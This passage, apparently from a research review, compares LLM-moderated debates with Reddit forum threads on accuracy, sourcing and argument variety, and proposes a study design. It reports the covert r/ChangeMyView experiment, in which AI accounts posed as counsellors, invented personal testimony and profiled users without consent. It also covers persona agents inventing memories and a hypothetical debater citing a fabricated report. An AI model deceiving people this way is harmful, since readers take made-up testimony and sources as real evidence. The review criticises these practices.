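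In panels of seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges were different models, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% when all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference alone. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so either the mix of models or the personas could explain their advantage. The shared errors described earlier are a good reason to suspect that the mix of models explains it.

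The most promising way to judge a moderated debate is probably to have judges built on different models decide separately, then count their verdicts. The study did not test this exact setup, because all its voting panels of models used copies of one model.

### What DebateCV gained

DebateCV, the claim-checking system introduced at the start, is closer to a sourced debate because both debaters argue from documents. In tests by He and colleagues, it checked 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims investigated by fact-checking organisations. The agent that runs the debate must choose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting and selectively chosen evidence.

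The debaters received the evidence that human fact-checkers had used, the results of an automatic search, or nothing at all.

| System | Fact-checkers' evidence | Search results | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, trained for the task | 80.4% | 70.2% | 57.6% |
| DebateCV, trained moderator | 83.4% | 72.0% | 65.0% |
| One model, untrained (GPT-4o) | 64.2% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Two cooperating agents, untrained (GPT-4o) | 75.2% | 57.0% | 40.6% |
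| DebateCV, untrained moderator (GPT-4o) | 75.8% | 57.4% | 41.6% |

Among the trained systems, debate added 3.0 points with the fact-checkers' evidence and 1.8 points with search results. The second gain is statistically significant but small, at nine more correct verdicts out of 500.

The untrained systems gain much more over a single model, but two agents that worked together did almost as well as two that argued. Going over the evidence several times may matter more than having an opponent. The comparison slightly disadvantages debate, because DebateCV's debaters used the smaller GPT-4o mini while both cooperating agents used GPT-4o.

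One claim was that the US Senate had confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. A single model found two dates in the documents and ruled that the evidence conflicted. In DebateCV, one debater cited the Senate vote on October 26, and the other argued that "confirmed" could mean taking up the post the next day. Their disagreement showed what each date referred to. The moderator noted that the claim was about the vote and correctly ruled that it was supported.

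Training made the moderator much less likely to give a neutral verdict when the evidence clearly pointed one way. An untrained moderator based on Llama 3.1 had a false-positive rate of 26.2% for "conflicting evidence" and 9.4% for "not enough evidence". He and colleagues suspect that it tended to avoid contradicting either debater. They generated debates on claims with known verdicts, then trained the moderator on its correct rulings and on corrected versions of its mistakes, which lowered the two rates to 1.5% and 2.0%.

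A moderator that tries to be fair to both sides could easily make the same mistake by giving an even-handed verdict when only one debater has the evidence. It should still be even-handed when enforcing word limits.

### Models as assessors of arguments

Besides picking the true answer, a judge may have to decide whether an argument gives reasons, whether those reasons are relevant, and whether a reply addresses an objection. These judgments matter more when the motion has no true answer.

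*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. Five professional annotators rated the arguments without knowing that any of the debaters were models. Four other models then did the same task.

The annotators agreed closely on the arguments, at 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' agreement with them ranged from 0 to 0.6 depending on the model and the question, and no model averaged more than about 0.3. Models often labelled an argument as giving no reasons when the annotators thought it did. Yet the debating models had changed some people's minds, so writing a convincing argument doesn't prove that a model can assess one.

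The models also sometimes named a winner other than the debater whose arguments they had scored higher. This happened 41% of the time, compared with 27% for the annotators. The models chose the second player, usually a model, in 62% of debates and almost never declared a draw, while the annotators chose that player in 37% and declared a draw in 24%. The first player was usually a person, so the models may have preferred either machine writing or the second position in the transcript.

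The four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are now old, and newer ones may agree better with people. The annotators' verdicts were not very reliable either, with agreement of only 0.41 on who had won. Judges may be more consistent on narrow questions, such as whether a debater answered an objection, than on who won.

Human judges rarely notice false claims, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* found that presentation can sway them.

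### What readers look at

A debate might still help readers by drawing their attention to views they would otherwise ignore. *Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by tracking the eye movements of 40 university participants as they explored eight controversial topics, including animal testing and a universal basic income. Each participant used both a system in which characters played by GPT-4 took turns debating the topic and a search engine that placed snippets from web articles in columns for and against.

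Participants spent 52% of their reading time on opposing views in the debate and 54% in the search engine, after an adjustment for the number of characters on each side. The difference was not significant. Participants moved slightly away from their original opinions with both systems, and the debate had no advantage over the search engine.

One reason was that participants could choose the characters. On average they picked almost one more ally than opponent, and those who picked more opponents tended to change their opinions more. The researchers also left out sessions in which someone picked characters from only one side, so the debate may have done worse in ordinary use than these figures suggest.

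A debate with two assigned sides removes that choice, though readers can still skim the side they dislike. It might therefore do better, but nobody has tested such a display in this way. In the experiment, people with a strong tendency to seek out agreement generally looked at opposing views less. The debate seemed to weaken that tendency, but the effect was not statistically significant.

The debate had no sources for readers to look at because Shi and colleagues had removed retrieval from the system after finding that it made replies too slow for eye tracking. The characters therefore argued from GPT-4's training, while the search engine provided evidence from the web. A debate with links and quotations might hold readers' attention better, or readers might skip the added material.

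### When the moderator is also the judge

An agent that both moderates and judges a debate bases its verdict on a record it has shaped. Suppose the moderator of the speed-limit debate had wrongly deleted the claim about bus delays instead of recording the narrower version. As judge, it would then find the case against the motion weak, and anyone who read its summary would think the verdict sensible. A separate judge who had the full transcript, including deletions, could notice the error.

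Some evidence also supports combining the roles. In *Meta-Moderator*, described earlier, accuracy was highest when one trained model both ended the debate and chose the answer. Such a model can end the debate once it has enough information to decide, but that may be well before the debaters have checked each other's sources. It could therefore give accurate verdicts and still leave readers with unchecked citations.

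Letting an untrained agent extend the debate until it is confident does not solve the problem. In DebateCV, the untrained moderator reached most of its correct verdicts after one round, and its error rate rose in later rounds. He et al. point out that harder claims probably take longer to debate, so the extra rounds may not have caused the errors.

As a precaution, organisers could ask the judge for an answer before the debate as well as after it. If the judge would have given the same verdict from the motion alone, the debate may have added only a justification. The October 2026 results suggest that this would happen often, since the commercial models were right at least 84% of the time before reading the debate. When the answer is unknown, organisers could use a different model for the moderator and several others for the judges, and withhold the moderator's summaries from the judges.

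### Right verdicts, bad sources

DebateCV shows most clearly that accuracy depends only weakly on evidence. Its trained moderator gave the right verdict on 72.0% of claims when the debaters had search results and on 65.0% when they had no evidence. The moderator may have memorized some claims in training or learned which verdicts are most common, either of which would produce right answers without any good sources.

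AVeriTeC has a second score that counts a correct verdict only if the system also found adequate evidence. DebateCV got 54.4% on that score with search results. So 17.6% of the claims, about a quarter of those it judged correctly, received the right verdict without adequate evidence. This test compares the wording of the evidence with that of the evidence human fact-checkers used, so it may reject a good source that is worded differently.

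A judge can even be right because the debaters' evidence is poor. One AVeriTeC claim was that Daniel Andrews, then premier of the Australian state of Victoria, had sold water rights to China. The debater for the claim pointed to Andrews's friendliness towards Chinese investors and to Chinese ownership of water rights. The opposing debater replied that Andrews had promoted business cooperation, not water deals. Neither had direct evidence about a sale, so the moderator correctly ruled that there was not enough evidence.

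In its COVID-19 experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* gave the debaters reliable sources that supported the true answer and misinformation that supported the false one. The judges could not open any of these sources. They were right 70.1% of the time after the debates.

Quoting the supplied material accurately would not have guaranteed good sourcing either. The researchers took short extracts from search results and had GPT-4o expand them so that debaters had enough to cite. They tried to keep the expansions faithful to the originals, but if GPT-4o added a detail that was not on the source page, a debater could quote the expanded text exactly and still misstate the source.

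A correct verdict also doesn't show that every citation in a debate is real, and there may be dozens. Suppose the judge in the speed-limit debate correctly decides that injuries fell after the change. The debater for the motion cited four sound studies and the council report that does not exist. This counts as a success in the experiment, but a resident who copies the council report into a forum comment will be repeating a fabricated citation from the winning side.

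A judge can also reach the wrong answer when every citation is accurate. Both debaters might cite real studies correctly but miss the city's own trial, the only direct evidence on that city's streets. If injuries rose in that trial but fell everywhere else, the judge would give the wrong answer.

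## Models and people compared on the same questions

Most experiments on judges compare one arrangement of models with another, so they don't show whether a reader would have learned more from a forum thread. A few studies give models and people the same questions, but they measure wins, style or variety, and none checks both the models' and the people's sources.

### Oxford-style debates

In an Oxford-style debate, two sides argue for and against a motion and the audience decides who won. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 such debates between Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, and 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns. Five raters, who did not know the debaters' identities, named a winner and scored 11 qualities from 0 to 100.

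The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. That percentage presumably represents 256 of the raters' 500 separate verdicts, since 100 debates can't produce a fraction of a win. This is six more than an even split, so the contest was effectively a tie. The model generally scored higher than the people on presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, but it scored about the same on evidence, originality and convincingness.

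A score for evidence measures how well supported a speech seems to the rater. If the model cites four studies, one of them invented, and its opponent cites two real ones, a rater who doesn't look them up could easily give both speeches the same score.

The human side was also much stronger than a typical forum. Experienced debaters are a hard comparison group, as are the people who wrote the arguments that debate coaches rated below DeepDebater's in the test by Roush and colleagues. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, models led ordinary crowdworkers by 8.2 points, nearly twice their lead over elite debaters. A model that ties with experts on evidence scores would probably beat the average forum commenter on them.

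### Replies to the same forum posts

Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2024) compared models with forum users in *Auditing Counterfire*. They gave several models 2,000 political posts from r/ChangeMyView, along with relevant passages retrieved from Wikipedia and four news organisations, and asked for counter-arguments of about 120 words. In one version the model had to report facts and evidence, and in another it had to ask the reader questions. Crowdworkers then ranked GPT-3.5's replies against human ones.

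| Style of reply | Average rank, human | Average rank, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports facts and evidence | 2.19 | 2.56 |
| Asks the reader questions | 2.24 | 2.93 |

Lower ranks are better, so people ranked better than the model in both styles, even though the model had evidence to work from. Verma and colleagues conclude that readers preferred the questioning style to the evidence-based one, but the average ranks are better for the evidence-based style. This makes the study weak evidence on whether readers value evidence.

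Another comparison on the same forum had the opposite result. In *I understand your perspective*, crowdworkers compared replies from GPT-3.5 and two small open-weight models with human comments that had earned a delta. In 83% of cases, they thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. These models had received only the post and a line telling them they had one chance to change the poster's view, with no evidence to draw on. Nearly all of their replies expressed trust in the poster, which delta-winning comments rarely did.

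The two studies used different instructions and survey questions, so they don't show that supplying evidence made the models less appealing. But a researcher could report that readers prefer people or that they prefer models, depending on which study they chose.

In *AI Argues Differently*, Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues (2025) compared the writing in human and model replies to 13,498 social and political posts on r/ChangeMyView. For each post, they took the direct replies with the most and the fewest upvotes and added one reply from each of the same three models. Software then measured 301 features of the language and 27 of argument quality.

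The models' replies had fuller justifications, more explicit expressions of respect and a more positive tone than people's replies. People referred to other participants more often and were more likely to ask for a justification. They also used a more varied vocabulary, measured as the number of different words divided by the total. That ratio falls as a text gets longer, so length may explain part of the difference. The quality scores came from trained classifiers, which can detect the form of a justification but don't check whether it is true.

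One post argued that atheists in Western nations no longer face meaningful persecution. A human commenter replied that some US states bar atheists from public office, and that a business owner in Arkansas must acknowledge a belief in God to hold a liquor licence. The commenter then began a story about an atheist co-worker. A model's reply opened with the point that atheists still face discrimination in many parts of the world, and violence in some countries.

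Neither passage cites a source, so both would score zero on most measures of sourcing. But the human reply gives a reader much more to check, since anyone could look up the Arkansas licensing rules. The model's opening is so broad that it hardly bears on Western nations.

The models in these three studies are several generations old, and current ones may be more specific. The human comments will stay useful longer, because later studies can run new models on the same posts.

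### The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView

The covert University of Zurich experiment used more capable models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B). The forum's users had not consented. The researchers used models to infer people's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their past posts, and some accounts posed as trauma counsellors or other professionals. Reddit's chief legal officer called this "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level." Moderators later released the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* analyses 1,532 of them.

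A model labelled each comment for the kinds of authority it appealed to. It found appeals to outside sources in 74.8% of the comments and to personal experience in 64.7%. The paper compares them with earlier studies of the forum, but gives no matching percentages for people. Those studies found that most human comments made no appeal to authority, and that those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources.

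If most human comments did not appeal to an outside source, the share of AI comments that did was at least 25 percentage points higher, provided that the earlier studies applied the labels in the same way. The human comments came from other threads, and no one has yet compared human and AI comments within the same threads.

An appeal to a source is much looser than a citation, since the category covers any reference to laws, research reports or published material. One of the printed examples is a claim that a proposal is unconstitutional, and another is a claim that China and Russia have excellent rail networks. Neither names a document that a reader could open. The analysis did not include opening any sources, so the 74.8% could cover accurate references, vague mentions of "research" and inventions alike. It is therefore not comparable to the 4.7% of r/ChangeMyView messages that contained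 a link in the study by McKay and colleagues.

The setup also favoured appeals to authority. For every post, the system drafted 16 replies, and a model chose which one to publish. The published comments had a median length of 226 words, long enough to include an appeal to authority. Verma and colleagues found a narrower range of phrases that signal authority in GPT-3.5's replies than in human ones. Heavy use of authority may therefore come from the instructions and the selection, and moderators could presumably instruct a debater to argue differently.

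### Testimony

The personal experience in those comments was invented. For example, one account wrote "I work in tech" and described meeting construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts.

Testimony is a person's report of what they saw, did or went through, offered as evidence, and it carries weight because the person was there. In the speed-limit debate, a bus driver who reports delays can also answer questions about the route, the time of day and any roadworks. A model can quote and cite a driver's published account, but it can't answer those questions and has no account of its own.

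Inventing a driver does harm even if the buses were late, because readers would treat the story as evidence independent of the bus company's figures, when those figures were the only evidence.

How much a debate loses without testimony depends on the motion. One driver's impression adds little to city-wide hospital data on injuries, and a model with a good search tool might find data that nobody on the forum knew about. Testimony is more useful when nobody has collected data, for example on whether drivers can read the new signs in heavy rain.

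Organisers could forbid debaters to claim personal experience and let residents submit signed statements for both sides to quote. The debate would then include some testimony, and readers would know whose it was. But a driver who happened to read the debate still couldn't correct it, as they could on a forum.

### How many different arguments appear

A debate can also leave out an argument because no model generates it. The uniqueness figures given earlier from Kim and colleagues, 65.3% for human writers' main arguments and 3.4% for models', depend on what counts as a match. The researchers had a model extract the main argument of each essay, then compare every pair of arguments in the same debate and label them equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. An argument counted as unique if it was neither equivalent to nor strongly overlapping with any other in its group.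 The model's judgments of whether two arguments substantially overlapped matched those of each of two human annotators 93% of the time.

An argument is more likely to have a match in a larger group, so the researchers compared groups at the same sample size. Suppose five residents write about the speed limit. Three argue from injuries, one from noise and one from bus delays. Two of the five arguments are unique, or 40%. If the comparison group has only three essays, the researchers calculate the expected share for a random sample of three residents. The noise and bus arguments are unique in any sample that includes them. An injury argument is unique only if the other two essays drawn are the noise and bus ones, which happens one time in six. The expected share is therefore (1 + 1 + 3 × 1/6) ÷ 5, or 50%. In general, for a group *G* and sample size *m*, where argument *i* has *d*ᵢ matches,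 the measure is the average over all arguments of C(|*G*| − 1 − *d*ᵢ, *m* − 1) ÷ C(|*G*| − 1, *m* − 1). C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*.

The gap between 65.3% and 3.4% probably overstates the difference between models and forum users. The human writers were essayists invited by the *New York Times*, whose editors have good reason to choose people who disagree. Forum users aren't selected this way, and many of them repeat a popular point. The researchers also took several essays from each of five models and kept only one representative argument per model, which would tend to remove a model's more unusual answers.

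The pattern still held in longer essays from *Boston Review* forums, where 78.6% of human arguments were unique, compared with 18.4% of models' arguments. In the six newest forums, some of which were published after three of the models had finished training, the figures were 84.0% and 35.6%. Memorisation of the essays is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern.

Asking the models for variety reduced repetition more than it improved their coverage of the arguments people had made. Between 45% and 82% of a model's arguments were then unique, depending on the model, and the best model had a higher share than the human writers. But each model still missed about half of the distinct human arguments. Kim and colleagues did not measure quality, so some of the models' extra arguments may have been better than the human ones they missed.

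The models' supporting points were also alike. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. This matters for sourcing because writers put their evidence in their supporting points. One point in a Claude essay relied on unnamed research on reoffending, while a human writer on flood protection used the case of Hurricane Sandy. An opponent can look up Hurricane Sandy but has to guess which research the Claude essay was referring to.

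In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) make the closest comparison with ordinary forum users. They took 120 Reddit threads from before ChatGPT, with 48,315 human comments, and had GPT-5.2 write 15 comments in response to each opening post. In some runs, they also gave the model a persona, made up of an age group, a gender, a writing style and sample comments by real users.

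| | People | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per comment | 34 | 79 | 36 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.108 | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| Similarity between comments in a thread | 0.225 | 0.541 | 0.458 |

Higher similarity means the comments are closer in meaning. Length can't explain most of the gap, because comments written with personas were about as short as human ones and still twice as similar. But a joke or an off-topic remark also lowers similarity, so some of the human variety may be noise. The threads covered entertainment, gaming, technology and relationships. The researchers did not look at sources.

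Assigning two debaters opposite sides makes them argue for different conclusions, but it doesn't widen the range of reasons given for each side. A forum with 50 commenters has an advantage there.

### A bot that adds missing arguments

A model could instead join a human discussion and add arguments that the participants haven't raised. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-based bot broadens the range of arguments in online discussions*, tested this in two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five discussed for ten minutes whether health services should use AI. The researchers had already compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, a model compared the conversation with the list, and the bot posted one of the missing arguments in a message beginning "Have you considered".

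The bot's label varied between groups. In the first experiment, it was presented as either an ordinary participant called Alex or a moderator. The second experiment added labels identifying it as an AI.

| Average number of distinct arguments per group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| AI participant | | 16.4 |
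| AI moderator | | 16.6 |

Groups made 8% to 13% more distinct arguments when the bot was labeled a moderator than when there was no bot. Disclosing that the bot was an AI made no significant difference. Labeling it a participant worked less reliably, and neither participant label had a significant effect on individuals in the second experiment.

These totals include all the arguments people mentioned, even those they mentioned in response to the bot. The bot introduced three arguments per discussion, so an increase of one or two could just mean that people took up some of its suggestions. That is still useful if the group would otherwise have ignored those arguments, but it doesn't show that the bot led people to think of new ones themselves.

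The bots also had drawbacks. In the second experiment, people in all four bot conditions felt they had less opportunity to contribute, and in three of the four they rated the discussion as less representative. Three interruptions may feel like a lot in a ten-minute chat.

The bot did not improve sourcing. Its account was labelled as the moderator, yet it gave one group no source for the fact-checkable claim that AI "can offer more reliable performance in healthcare". The bot also depended on a list that people had prepared, so using it on a new motion would require a new survey or a model that could compile the list itself.

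Chakraborty and colleagues ran a second hybrid experiment, in which 221 students discussed Thanksgiving memories in nine online threads over four days. In six of the threads, an AI agent could reply after every two human comments. The researchers warned everyone in the consent form that AI might take part, but did not label the AI comments. Without AI, 63% of students received no reply, compared with 27% with ordinary agents and 21% with persona agents. Much of this drop was automatic, since the agents were there to reply.

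The students' own comments also became more varied, with similarity falling from 0.40 to about 0.30. This result is more interesting because it excludes the agents' text, but with only three threads per condition, one unusual thread could have a large effect. The persona agents often shared personal experiences. Their Thanksgiving memories were necessarily invented, which was also a fault of the covert experiment.

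In a thread on speed limits, a better bot would be openly labelled as a bot and would post links and quotations instead of stories. It might point out that nobody had mentioned the city's own trial, link to the report, and leave the residents, including the bus driver, to argue about it. Neither experiment tested a bot that cited sources, so it is unknown whether people would open the report.

### How to compare sourcing directly

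No published study appears to compare the sourcing of moderated debates between two models with that of forum threads. Chakraborty and colleagues used the closest method, matching each generated conversation to a real thread. A study of sourcing could match four kinds of text on each motion in the same way.

| Text, 1,200 words each | How researchers would obtain it | What it would reveal when set against the debate |
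|---|---|---|
| Moderated debate | Two models with search, three turns each, with the moderator's words included in the limit | |
| Average forum comments | Comments drawn at random from the matching thread | Whether the debate beats what a casual reader sees |
| Best forum comments | Comments from the same thread with a delta or the most votes | Whether it beats a good selection |
| Single-model report | The same model and search tool, asked to cover both sides with no opponent or moderator | Whether debating adds anything to searching |

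Existing comparisons with people leave out the last row, the plain report. If a debate beats a forum, the reason may be that a model can search quickly and write at length, and a model writing a plain report would have the same advantage. For a fair comparison, that model would need as many searches as the debaters and moderator had combined.

The researchers would take their motions from r/ChangeMyView threads that depend on facts and predate ChatGPT. For a fair comparison with the people in those threads, the models should search only pages that existed when the thread was active, excluding the thread itself. The models may still have seen the thread or later research in training. A smaller set of recent threads would show whether this matters, as the newest *Boston Review* forums did for Kim and colleagues.

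Chakraborty and colleagues measured 34 words per comment, so 1,200 words would be about 35 comments, though r/ChangeMyView users often write longer comments. Models can keep to a length reasonably well when told to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues aimed for an average of 51 words per message and got 55. Results should be reported both per claim and per text, because the two measures can favour different sides.

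Comparing the best comments in a thread with a single debate favours the forum, because those comments were selected from dozens. Publishing the best of 16 drafts, as in the covert experiment, gives the model a similar advantage. The researchers could run each debate several times and compare a randomly chosen run with randomly chosen comments. Readers could then pick the best run for comparison with the best comments.

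Hiding usernames would not hide whether a person or a model wrote a reply. Dönmez and colleagues built a simple classifier that recognised model replies with more than 98% accuracy, and experienced readers may pick up some of the same signs. To get around this, one team could restate each fact-checkable claim in a plain sentence and list its source. A second team would see only the sentence and the source, and check whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim fully, partially or not at all, and whether the claim is true. Old forum links will often be dead, so the checkers would need archived copies, and they should count a page with no surviving copy as missing, not as fabricated.

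Other readers would see the whole texts, look for straw men and guess whether a person or a model wrote each one. The researchers could then test whether readers who guessed correctly gave different ratings. These readers should be people, not models, because when Kim and colleagues gave six automatic evaluators pairs of human and model essays with the same main argument, five preferred the model's essay in at least 89% of debates.

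To measure omissions, specialists on each motion would list its five most important pieces of evidence, including those that are awkward for either side, before anyone reads the texts. Each text's score would be the number of these it mentions. First-hand reports would be counted separately, so that the forum isn't penalised for them and nobody gains by inventing one.

Claims in the same thread tend to resemble one another, so the number of motions matters more to the study's sample size than the number of claims. If the gap between debate and forum varies across motions with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the study would need about 70 motions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of 10 points. Checking 15 claims from each of the four texts for each motion would mean checking 4,200 claims. If two people spent ten minutes each on every claim, the work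 would take 1,400 hours, which is expensive, but a funded project could afford it.

Suppose sources support 55% of the claims in the debate, 56% in the single-model report, 35% in the best forum comments and 10% in the average ones. The debate would be much better sourced than the forum, but a single model would have done about as well without an opponent or a moderator. If the report's figure were only 40%, the debate format would have been worth the extra effort, and a further test without the moderator could show which part of it helped.

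The omission score could complicate either result. If the debate mentions two of the five key pieces of evidence and the best comments mention four, the thread is better for learning what evidence exists, although the debate is better for finding well-supported sentences.
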